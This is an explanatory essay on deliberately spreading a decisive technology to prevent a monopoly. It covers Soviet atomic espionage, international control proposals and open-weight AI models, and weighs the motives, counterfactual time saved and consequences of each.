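# Deliberately Spreading a Decisive Technology to Prevent Monopoly: From the Atomic Bomb to AI

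## What it means to spread a technology in order to prevent a monopoly

In late 1944 Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the secret Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the United States was building the first atomic bombs, passed a description of the bomb's implosion principle to the Soviet Union. Hall later explained that he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, in a statement published in The Spokesman-Review's 1997 article *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*.

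People have also spread technologies other than weapons, for much the same reason: they thought a single holder was dangerous and wanted there to be more. Governments have ordered firms to share their patents. Programmers have published encryption software that their own government wanted to keep at home. Technology companies now post powerful AI models for anyone to download. Scores of firms defended this practice in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), partly on the grounds that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

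A *decisive technology* is one whose sole holder could gain lasting military, political or economic dominance over others. The definition requires only that dominance be possible, because people usually have to decide what to do about such a technology before they know how decisive it is. A *monopoly* exists when one holder, whether a state, a firm or a bloc that acts as one, has the technology and can keep everyone else from using it. A monopoly may depend on secrecy, law, or control of a scarce input such as uranium or computer chips, and anyone who wants to break it has to know which.

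*Deliberate spread* means giving others a technology on purpose so that no one holds it alone. This excludes theft by an outsider and sales made purely for money, though real motives are often mixed. *Proliferation* is the wider spread of a technology to more holders, including ones the original spreader never intended. *Stability* means that no holder gains by attacking, coercing or shutting out the others. It is narrower than peace or justice, since two armed powers can be stable towards each other and still treat their smaller neighbours badly.

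### Four routes

A leak comes from an insider who has access to the technology but no authority to share it. The insider picks the first recipient, and the owner may not find out for years. Nobody can undo a leak, because recipients keep what they have learned, and the leaker cannot impose conditions on a foreign intelligence service. The AI equivalent would be an employee who smuggles out a copy of a company's model. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

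A gift comes from the technology's holder, usually a state, which chooses the recipient. The donor can ask for inspections or a promise not to pass the technology on. It can also stop sending fuel, spare parts or engineers, which may stall the recipient's programme, but it can't take back blueprints it has already sent.

A licence mostly spreads permission, whereas a leak spreads knowledge. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date, during which nobody else may make, use or sell it without the owner's consent. In return, the owner must disclose how the invention works, clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. So in principle the knowledge is already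 public, and the courts uphold the monopoly, but only in countries where the owner has obtained a patent. A licence is the owner's permission to use the invention on agreed terms, which fix the payment, purpose, territory and duration.

Normally the owner of a technology chooses who may license it. In *compulsory licensing*, a government orders the owner to let others use it, with or without payment. *Article 31* of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, now requires adequate payment, use mainly to supply the home market, and an end to the licence once the circumstances behind it have gone and are unlikely to return. Before the agreement, governments set their own terms.

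In a *patent pool*, the owners decide as a group whether to share their technology. Japan Patent Office (2009) uses the American definition, an agreement by which two or more owners license patents to one another or to third parties. According to WIPO, a pool typically offers outsiders one standard licence and divides the fees among its members. Pools can also concern competition authorities, especially when they combine substitute patents, because firms that might have undercut one another then sell on a single set of terms, and the pool can replace one monopoly with another.

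Any of these licences is legally easy to reverse, since it can expire or a court or the parties can end it. But by then the licensee has built a factory and trained its staff, and it keeps that skill after the licence ends.

Publishing a technology lets anyone who wants it take it. The current example is the *open-weight model*, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. *Compute*, the other main ingredient, is the chips and running time needed to train and operate a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a free download gives recipients the product of that spending, but not the chips needed to run the model.

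Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Deleting a model from a website will stop casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. Licence terms are a weak substitute for being able to withdraw a model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

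Users reach a *closed model* only through its developer's service, so their access can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later. No government could do this to a published file, but customers of a closed service have only an account, not the technology itself.

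### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its setting, the case for spreading a decisive technology comes to this:

1. The monopoly would be real and lasting.
2. Its holder would abuse it.
3. The act of spreading would shorten it.
4. The new holders would check one another.
5. The technology would not travel on to worse hands.

A country or company can lead in a technology without having a monopoly on it, and there is little reason to spread the technology deliberately if a monopoly would collapse within a year anyway. The strongest claims that an AI monopoly would be permanent concern systems that nobody has built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the first holder of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, makes its position permanent by stopping every rival programme through threats or war. *Preparing for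 the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a quieter route, in which a country or company with a temporary lead secures rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials or the best sites for power generation before others recognise their value. Present leads are short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. The main disagreement is over whether a lead of several months could ever be enough to exclude everyone else permanently, and evidence from today's market cannot settle it.

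The premise that a monopolist will abuse its power is the hardest to test in advance, because it is a forecast of what particular people will do with power they have not yet had. One can examine a patent owner's past prices and refusals, but with a new weapon there may be no record. Fear of monopoly favours spreading a technology only if one also distrusts the likely winner, since a person who is sure that a lasting monopoly is coming may simply want the right party to have it. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said its primary worry was that authoritarian governments would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to achieve "permanent military superiority". Its first remedy was to keep powerful chips out of China, which is the opposite of spreading the technology.

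A transfer shortens a monopoly only if it supplies what the others lacked. A firm with a licence but no factory can hardly compete. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned in 2024 that open weights might make the market look more competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could make it either harder or easier for a small group to take control. If every developer has the same algorithms, computing power and data decide who leads. Computing power is fairly widely distributed and can be bought, so influence would roughly follow existing wealth, and no small laboratory could take everything with one lucky discovery. But if computing power is already plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness makes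 control by a small group more likely. Under closed development, each group must make every discovery itself, which favours large groups by more than their size alone would suggest. Under open development, everyone has all the ideas except the last, and a group's chance of finding it grows only in proportion to its size, so a handful of people might win outright. Bostrom did not think anyone could yet tell which of these situations would arise.

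The hope that new holders will check one another depends on their number and on the *offence-defence balance*, the relative advantage of attackers over defenders. Two powers that can each ruin the other may both refrain from attacking. Bostrom's counterexample is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. With many independent holders, he expected somebody to release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war, for blackmail or from a desire for catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each holder has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the organism in any year, a single holder has about an 18 per cent chance of doing so within twenty years. With twenty holders, the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. Deterrence might lower the yearly chance, but it does nothing to prevent accidents and little to stop people who want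 the catastrophe.

Rivalry creates risks even before the technology is ready. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to make a finished AI system safe. If a competitor is close behind, waiting means giving up the lead, possibly to someone more careless. He also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same code may all have the same flaw. Spreading the technology also increases the number of parties who must agree to any later treaty.

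Whether the technology goes on to reach more dangerous actors depends heavily on how it is spread. The recipient of a gift may guard it for decades or pass it on to others. Publication makes the technology available to everyone, including those dangerous actors, so its advocates have to argue that the technology is not dangerous enough to matter or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Safeguards inside a published AI model offer limited protection, since Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove them by training the model further on harmful examples.

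The premises are also in tension. If a technology is easy to copy, rivals will soon end the monopoly anyway, and the technology will also spread to people nobody wanted to have it. If it is hard to copy, the monopoly may well last, but a few leaked pages may do little to break it. The argument is strongest in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the technology is hard to invent, easy to give to one capable recipient, and hard for others to obtain from there.

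The argument also requires all five of its premises to be true. An 80 per cent chance is generous for some of them, but even if each had that chance and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33 per cent (0.8^5). The premises are not really independent, and someone who thinks the monopoly would be catastrophic may reasonably act on poor odds.

### What would have happened anyway

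Judging whether an act of spreading worked requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without it, and how soon. In a hypothetical case, one country alone has a new weapon, and its rival would need six years to build it unaided. If a scientist leaks the design and the rival builds the weapon in four years, the leak has brought parity two years sooner.

Now suppose that ten years pass without a war, and that the two powers are in balance for the last six. The leak added only years five and six to that balance, because the other four years would have come anyway. How much credit or blame the scientist deserves for those two years depends on whether the first country would have used its monopoly to attack or coerce anyone during them. That is a much narrower question than whether a balance of power keeps the peace. Harm should be counted the same way, so if the rival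 passes the weapon to a third country in year nine, and that country would otherwise have had it in year eleven, the leak has brought that danger forward by two years as well.

Nobody can observe the six years that the rival would have needed without the leak. Historians have to infer that figure from how far the rival's own work had got, forecasts made at the time, and how long comparable projects took. If the plausible range is four to eight years, and the rival took four with the leak, then the leak brought parity forward by anywhere from zero to four years. The effect of compulsory patent licensing is easier to measure because the law already fixes the date on which each patent expires. A licence lets other firms in before that date, and the open question is what they did with the extra years.

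AI researchers use a version of this test for harm. Bengio and colleagues describe it as *marginal risk*, meaning how much a model's release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They note that each release can look acceptable compared with the previous one even as the total risk grows, so the assessment depends heavily on which baseline the analyst picks.

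We can compare a spy with a court or a software company by asking four questions. The first is why they spread the technology, and whether they gave that reason at the time or only decades later, when they had a reputation to defend. The second is what they transferred, since an idea, a set of drawings, a quantity of plutonium, a legal permission and a working AI model help the recipient in very different ways. The third is what changed compared with what would have happened anyway. The fourth is where the technology went next, and whether it got there from the new holder, from the old one, or through somebody's independent work.

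## The scientists who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, like Hall, was a physicist at Los Alamos who sent the bomb's design to Moscow. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. The National Archives in London date his first offer of help to the Soviets to 1942, when he was working on the British bomb project, and his last contact to 1949. Fuchs and Hall used different couriers and neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet intelligence could check one account against the other.

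### From a design to a bomb

Hall was on leave in New York in October 1944 when he gave a writer for a Soviet newspaper a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Theodore Hall*. He later added details of the bomb itself and of several ways to purify plutonium. Fuchs knew more, and he described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, a month before the first test, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. In September he told his courier how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. In October Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the bomb, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

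The plan was valuable because plutonium is harder to use in a bomb than uranium. Uranium-235 and plutonium are both *fissile materials*, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction once enough of the material comes together. In a uranium bomb, a gun can fire one piece into another. But some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, and the neutrons they give off would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, so the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos solved this problem by surrounding a ball of plutonium with conventional explosives that crush it from every side at once. The Stanford historian David Holloway explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on and that the problem was entirely new to them.

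A country that knows all this still has to make the fissile material, which is most of the work, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). The spies sent some information about how to make it, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the process themselves. According to official Soviet figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

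In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. A mission to occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble with plutonium production closed the first production reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. It tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after Fuchs had described the design.

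### Why they did it

In the 1997 statement in which he spoke of an American monopoly, Hall said he had planned only "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" to reveal that the project existed (Los Angeles Times, *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets*, 1999). Wellerstein is suspicious of Hall's talk of a balance of power, which he calls "an easier thing to say in 1997 than in 1944", and he sees a good deal of ego in a 19-year-old who was sure he understood the world. The Independent's *Obituary* says we have little but Hall's own word for how he became a spy. It also says that he mixed with communist sympathisers at Harvard, later joined the Communist Party, and eventually admitted having misjudged "the nature of the Soviet state".

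If Hall thought well of the Soviet government in 1944, he was not neutral when he chose it as a counterweight. But he may still have feared a monopoly then, rather than inventing that motive in old age, because other people on the project voiced the same fear at the time.

Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the bomb project in Canada, is the clearest case of a scientist who passed secrets to prevent an American monopoly. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union general information and a small sample of enriched uranium. After he was exposed in 1946, he explained that he had wanted to make sure atomic energy "was not confined to U.S.A." The Federation of American Scientists, an organisation founded by atomic scientists, reprinted these words in a 1994 report. His explanation fits his decision to stop meeting his contacts once the United States had published an official account of the project and international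 control looked possible. Neither development would have given him a reason to stop if his main aim had been to serve Soviet intelligence.

Fuchs fits much less well. Wellerstein's verdict on him is "Ideology, all the way". Fuchs had risked his life as a communist student in Germany, and he offered his services in 1942, three years before anyone had a bomb to monopolise. In his confession of 27 January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that the work was going on, but agreed when they asked for more. Elsewhere in the confession he said that he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" at the time and believed the Western Allies were letting Germany and Russia bleed each other to death. After the war he developed doubts and began to choose what he handed over, but he continued passing information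 until early 1949. In *Catching Fuchs*, a review in History Today, the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite also credits him with believing that nobody should monopolise the secrets of nature. If he did believe this, it is hard to say how much it influenced him, because his communism already gave him a reason to help the Soviet Union.

Both men said they meant to reveal only that the project existed, but both ended up giving away the bomb's design. A leaker may plan to pass on just enough to restore a balance, but the foreign intelligence service receiving the secrets wants the rest.

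David Greenglass, a technician at Los Alamos, testified that if both great powers had the bomb "they would offset each other". He also believed that the Soviet leaders were geniuses who used force only with pain in their hearts. Harry Gold, Fuchs's courier, had mild sympathy for the Soviet Union but, according to Wellerstein, mostly wanted friends. Melita Norwood, who gave Moscow technical secrets from Britain, had started spying in the 1930s, before any bomb project existed. The purest statement of the anti-monopoly case is attributed to an American physicist whom Soviet sources call Perseus, who wanted to dedicate his life to averting nuclear war but may never have existed. Historians also do not have a complete list of the real spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported on Oscar Seborer, whose work at Los Alamos for a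 family spy ring stayed hidden for 70 years.

So the fear of monopoly was probably decisive for Nunn May, important for Hall, and at most a secondary motive for Fuchs, who was the most valuable spy.

### How much time the spies saved

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) gave no calculation for the figure, only Dean's remark that Fuchs "knew all about it".

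Later estimates have not changed much. Braithwaite cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) gives about two years for Fuchs and Hall together. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* reports that Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, whose book made Hall's story public, put the figure for the pair at two to five years. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports that a disputed biography of Norwood claims five years for her alone. The largest estimates tend to come from books about particular spies.

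Holloway's estimate rests on more evidence, since he worked from Soviet scientific archives and interviews with the people who built the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book of the same name, says that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, roughly two to three years later than it did. Soviet physics was already strong. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium, though the German invasion kept their paper from being published.

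On 31 October 1946, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its analysts did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviet programme, so the forecast at first seems a cleaner test of how long an unaided Soviet Union would have taken. Read that way, it would suggest that spying saved between four months and four years.

But *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the analysts went wrong mainly on uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore. They gave too little weight to reports that a plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of calcium in a year. By July 1948 the CIA had pushed its most probable date for a Soviet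 bomb back to mid-1953, and it repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test. Because the surprise of 1949 came largely from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply, it is weak evidence of how much the spies helped.

Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, told Andrew Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that espionage had brought the first test forward by "two or three years". His team had sketches but not all the calculations, and had to redo every calculation in case the papers were a trap. Few of his colleagues knew the papers existed. Kurchatov presented the stolen ideas in seminars as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

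After the Soviet collapse, retired intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb, which infuriated the physicists. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) reports a lecture in which Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected the idea that Soviet scientists deserved little credit. Khariton had a professional interest in defending the scientists' role, so his concession that espionage saved them two or three years is more persuasive.

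Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate how much time the espionage saved. Soviet scientists repeated the work independently and did not fully trust what they received, so nobody can just subtract the stolen results from the total. The time saved also depends on which part of the project finishes last. Suppose, with invented dates, that the plutonium will be ready in mid-1949 and that unaided designers would finish the bomb in mid-1950. Stealing the design would save only one year, even if it spared the designers three years of work, because they would still have to wait for the plutonium. Information that gets a reactor running sooner can save more time than a complete bomb design.

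Khariton's team had started on its own design before switching to the American one, and it tested that earlier design in 1951. The bomb was smaller than the copy and twice as powerful. The timing partly supports Holloway's dates, although lessons from the first bomb would have sped up the team's work on its own design, and the years spent copying would have delayed it. Two years is a reasonable central guess for the time the espionage saved. An estimate much above three would imply that Soviet physicists were a good deal worse than their record suggests.

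The timing of the Soviet programme also limits how much credit the spies can be given. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in autumn 1941, but nobody acted on it for months, partly because Beria suspected disinformation. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima and revealed the most important fact about the weapon, that it worked.

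### What the American monopoly could do

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. If a monopoly gives its holder the power to coerce, the effect should be visible in those years.

According to Holloway, the United States had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union with defeat. Fuchs had told Moscow how small the arsenal was, and his information on production let Stalin discount the American monopoly years before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. This information may have affected Soviet conduct in those years more than the bomb design did.

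Some American officials hoped to use the bomb as leverage, and James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, thought it would put political pressure on the Soviet Union. But the US government never settled on a strategy for using it to win concessions. The two governments held no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, when talks opened on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control. Stalin expected blackmail and decided to look unafraid. Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and eastern Europe, and in mid-1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

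The United States broke the blockade with an airlift, not an atomic threat. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. But that would be deterrence, which is easier to achieve than coercion. Holloway thinks the monopoly also did harm, because Stalin's determination not to be intimidated hastened the collapse of the wartime alliance.

Political scientists have tried to settle the general question with statistics. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others, even after the researchers corrected for the possibility that they choose different disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory,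 and that using them as punishment would damage the attacker's own interests so much that the target doubts the threat.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable view of nuclear advantage in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He theorised that a crisis is a contest of risk-taking, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take more risk.

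The two results can both be true, since Sechser and Fuhrmann's concerns having the bomb and Kroenig's concerns having more bombs than a nuclear-armed opponent. Kroenig's cases exclude the American monopoly, because both sides in each case had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are more relevant to it, but four years of monopoly supply few cases, and a count of explicit threats misses any concession a government makes before it is threatened. Within those limits, the statistics agree with the history of 1945–49, when a few dozen atomic bombs won the United States very little obedience from other governments. Nobody knows whether several hundred would have won more.

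### The hydrogen bomb

The 1949 Soviet test raised American anxiety at once, while the Soviet Union still had almost nothing to deter an attack with. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the country had no bombs at all between its 1949 and 1951 tests. Breaking a monopoly can create a dangerous period when the newcomer looks threatening but cannot yet defend itself.

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work to continue on a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Fuchs had signed his confession four days earlier. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), says the news came too late to affect Truman's decision. Hirsch and Mathews, in *The H-Bomb* (1990), do not settle that question but say the case "definitely influenced" a second directive in March, which ordered an all-out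 programme. By then a British court had sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee had read his confession and said he was "shocked", as the Ashburton Guardian (1950) reported.

His spying probably mattered more to the January decision than his exposure did. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb won the argument by pointing out that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected and might already be ahead on the next weapon. If the spies brought that test forward, they allowed supporters to make this argument sooner. Moscow likewise responded to American progress. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in summer 1949, but Beria did nothing about it until Truman's announcement changed his mind. Stalin signed two decrees on the weapon before the end of February.

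Fuchs had also passed on American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, which turned out to be wrong. The early design, the "classical Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb to heat part of it. The fusion was supposed to spread along the cylinder like a flame. Calculations in 1950 showed that igniting it would take huge quantities of tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that is very expensive to produce in reactors. They also showed that the burning fuel would probably lose heat faster than it generated heat. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

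He was largely right. Citing the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov, Holloway reports that Soviet physicists worked on their version of the Super without success until early 1954. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, was based on a different idea, from Andrei Sakharov. Fuchs had also mentioned radiation implosion, which became central to the successful American design of 1951, but nobody in Moscow saw its importance at the time. Goncharov gives evidence that the Soviet Union learned nothing of interest from the first big American test in 1952, although Hirsch and Mathews had suspected that it learned the secret from the fallout.

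Intelligence from the United States prompted the first Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb, though Fuchs was not necessarily the source. Soviet scientists were already reporting on the idea in 1946. In 1948 Fuchs handed over information that led Moscow to set up two groups to investigate a design. His spying therefore helped push both countries towards the hydrogen bomb without giving either a way to build one.

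The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build far more weapons than a balance required. By 1960 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000, about 40,000 of them Soviet. The Soviet Union had meanwhile become a supplier itself, giving China extensive help in developing a bomb.

The Korean War is harder to attribute to the spies. It began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, but if Khariton was right about the plutonium, Stalin still had no atomic weapon to use, which weakens the case that the bomb emboldened him. The war did far more than the test to set off the large American military build-up of the early 1950s.

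Fuchs's spying also did a smaller harm by setting back an authorised transfer of atomic knowledge to an ally. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history article, reports that his arrest halted talks on atomic co-operation between Britain, the United States and Canada.

### Whether the leak prevented a war

The journalist Dave Lindorff makes the most ambitious claim for Hall and Fuchs. In *The Nation*, he argues that the United States might well have launched a nuclear strike to defend its monopoly, and that the early Soviet bomb thwarted plans for one. In *The Un-Oppenheimer*, a 2024 ScheerPost interview, he says the Pentagon calculated that destroying the Soviet Union as an industrial society would take about 400 bombs, and that the United States set out to build that many by 1950 although it expected no Soviet bomb for years. Lindorff gives Hall some of the credit for the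 fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

The plans deserve to be taken seriously, and Hall could not have known in 1944 that nobody would carry them out. But armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never intend to start, and a target list alone doesn't show that Truman would have ordered an attack. The Federation of American Scientists readily accepts that some of the spies may have feared a preventive war, but it concluded that the West was not inclined to start one. Holloway also cites a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union even with the thousand or so atomic bombs it had in 1953. If that is right, 400 would not have been enough either.

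The dates are a bigger problem for Lindorff's argument. If the United States had planned to strike before the Soviet Union could hit back, the Soviet test of August 1949 would have been a reason to hurry. The American stockpile was growing and the Soviet Union had almost no bombs, yet Truman did not attack, even after American troops were fighting in Korea.

The same dates limit how much credit or blame the spies can have. Holloway estimates that without them the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952, so the years in dispute are roughly 1949 to 1952. For much of that time the United States had an effective monopoly anyway, because a country that has tested a bomb but has none in store can't retaliate with one. Lindorff's best remaining argument is about Korea. Truman knew that the Soviet Union could make atomic bombs but not how many it had, and that uncertainty may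 have strengthened the case against using American ones there. The case would have been weaker if the first Soviet test had still been a year or two away.

The long, heavily armed peace between the two powers came later, and on all the serious estimates it would have come without Hall or Fuchs. According to Lindorff, Hall expected a stand-off to lead to a ban on nuclear weapons, as had happened with chemical and germ weapons, but the stand-off led to no such ban.

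## The failed offers to put atomic energy under international control

Hall and Fuchs passed information about the bomb to Moscow without their governments' knowledge. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began working with the Anglo-American bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb themselves, before it was finished, and to open talks on *international control*, meaning regulation of the weapon and the industry behind it by treaty or by an international body.

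### Bohr's case for an early approach

Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reproduces parts of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. He expected other countries to compete for the weapon eventually, so that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Preventing a secret race would require governments to be far more open about their industry and military preparations than ever before. He thought they would agree only in return for a guarantee of common security.

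Bohr's argument depended heavily on timing. In 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States had no bomb to threaten it with. In March 1945 he warned that approaching the Soviets only after preparations were far advanced might look like "an attempt at coercion". The first conversation did not have to reveal any secrets. Each government could ask the others what they would do if physics that everyone already knew led to such a weapon, and the answers would help show how sincere each government was.

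Bohr did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing weapons and plants (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studies the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI.

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt in August 1944 thinking he had made an impression. But in a secret agreement on 19 September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet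 about the more secret matters.

Roosevelt and Churchill suspected the wrong man, since Fuchs was already helping Moscow and Hall soon would be. Stalin would therefore have learned little from an official approach, but he would have seen his allies being candid about something he could check.

### The Smyth Report

After Hiroshima, the US government published far more than Bohr had wanted it to tell Stalin at the outset. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report described the basic science and the enormous scale of the work, and gave some indication of which methods of producing fissile material were worth trying. Smyth left out the bomb's detailed design and any mention of implosion, which Fuchs had already described to Moscow.

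Groves supported publishing the Smyth Report because he wanted to justify the project's cost and to build a "security fence" between what people could discuss in public and what they had to keep secret. He did not intend to share the bomb, so this was not a case of deliberate spread. But he badly misjudged how useful the report would be to the Soviet Union, where the secret police printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. Zaidi and Dafoe say the report helped the Soviet programme in early 1946, when engineers were struggling to build their first experimental reactor.

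One of Groves's cuts may also have helped the Soviets. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, in which a by-product of fission absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Groves removed the reference from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two.

### A common owner for the dangerous plants

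In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. The next month the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its under secretary. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos; and three company executives. After seven weeks they produced what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

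In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues rejected a treaty that relied on inspection alone. Under such a treaty, a country could legally make plutonium in a power reactor as long as it promised not to use it in bombs, and inspectors would have to catch any diversion. The group concluded that no inspection system could do this reliably, and that national ownership of such plants would itself encourage cheating.

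The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control all dangerous activities. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 from them, and making a weapon from the product. The Authority would therefore take ownership of uranium and thorium mines, refineries and production plants, including the American ones, and it alone would carry out research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate small research reactors and some power stations under licence.

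Common ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority were allowed to run uranium mines and plutonium plants, anyone else who ran one would be breaking the treaty, whatever they said it was for. The Authority would also do its own advanced research, because inspectors who had fallen behind the science might not recognise a new way to make a bomb.

The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none had a commanding share. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would see it happen. Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* quotes the consultants' estimate that a country would then need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to influence a war. Other countries could use that time to prepare, and they would have plants on their own territory. The scheme aimed to replace the monopoly with common ownership and,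 if that failed, to leave the major powers roughly equal.

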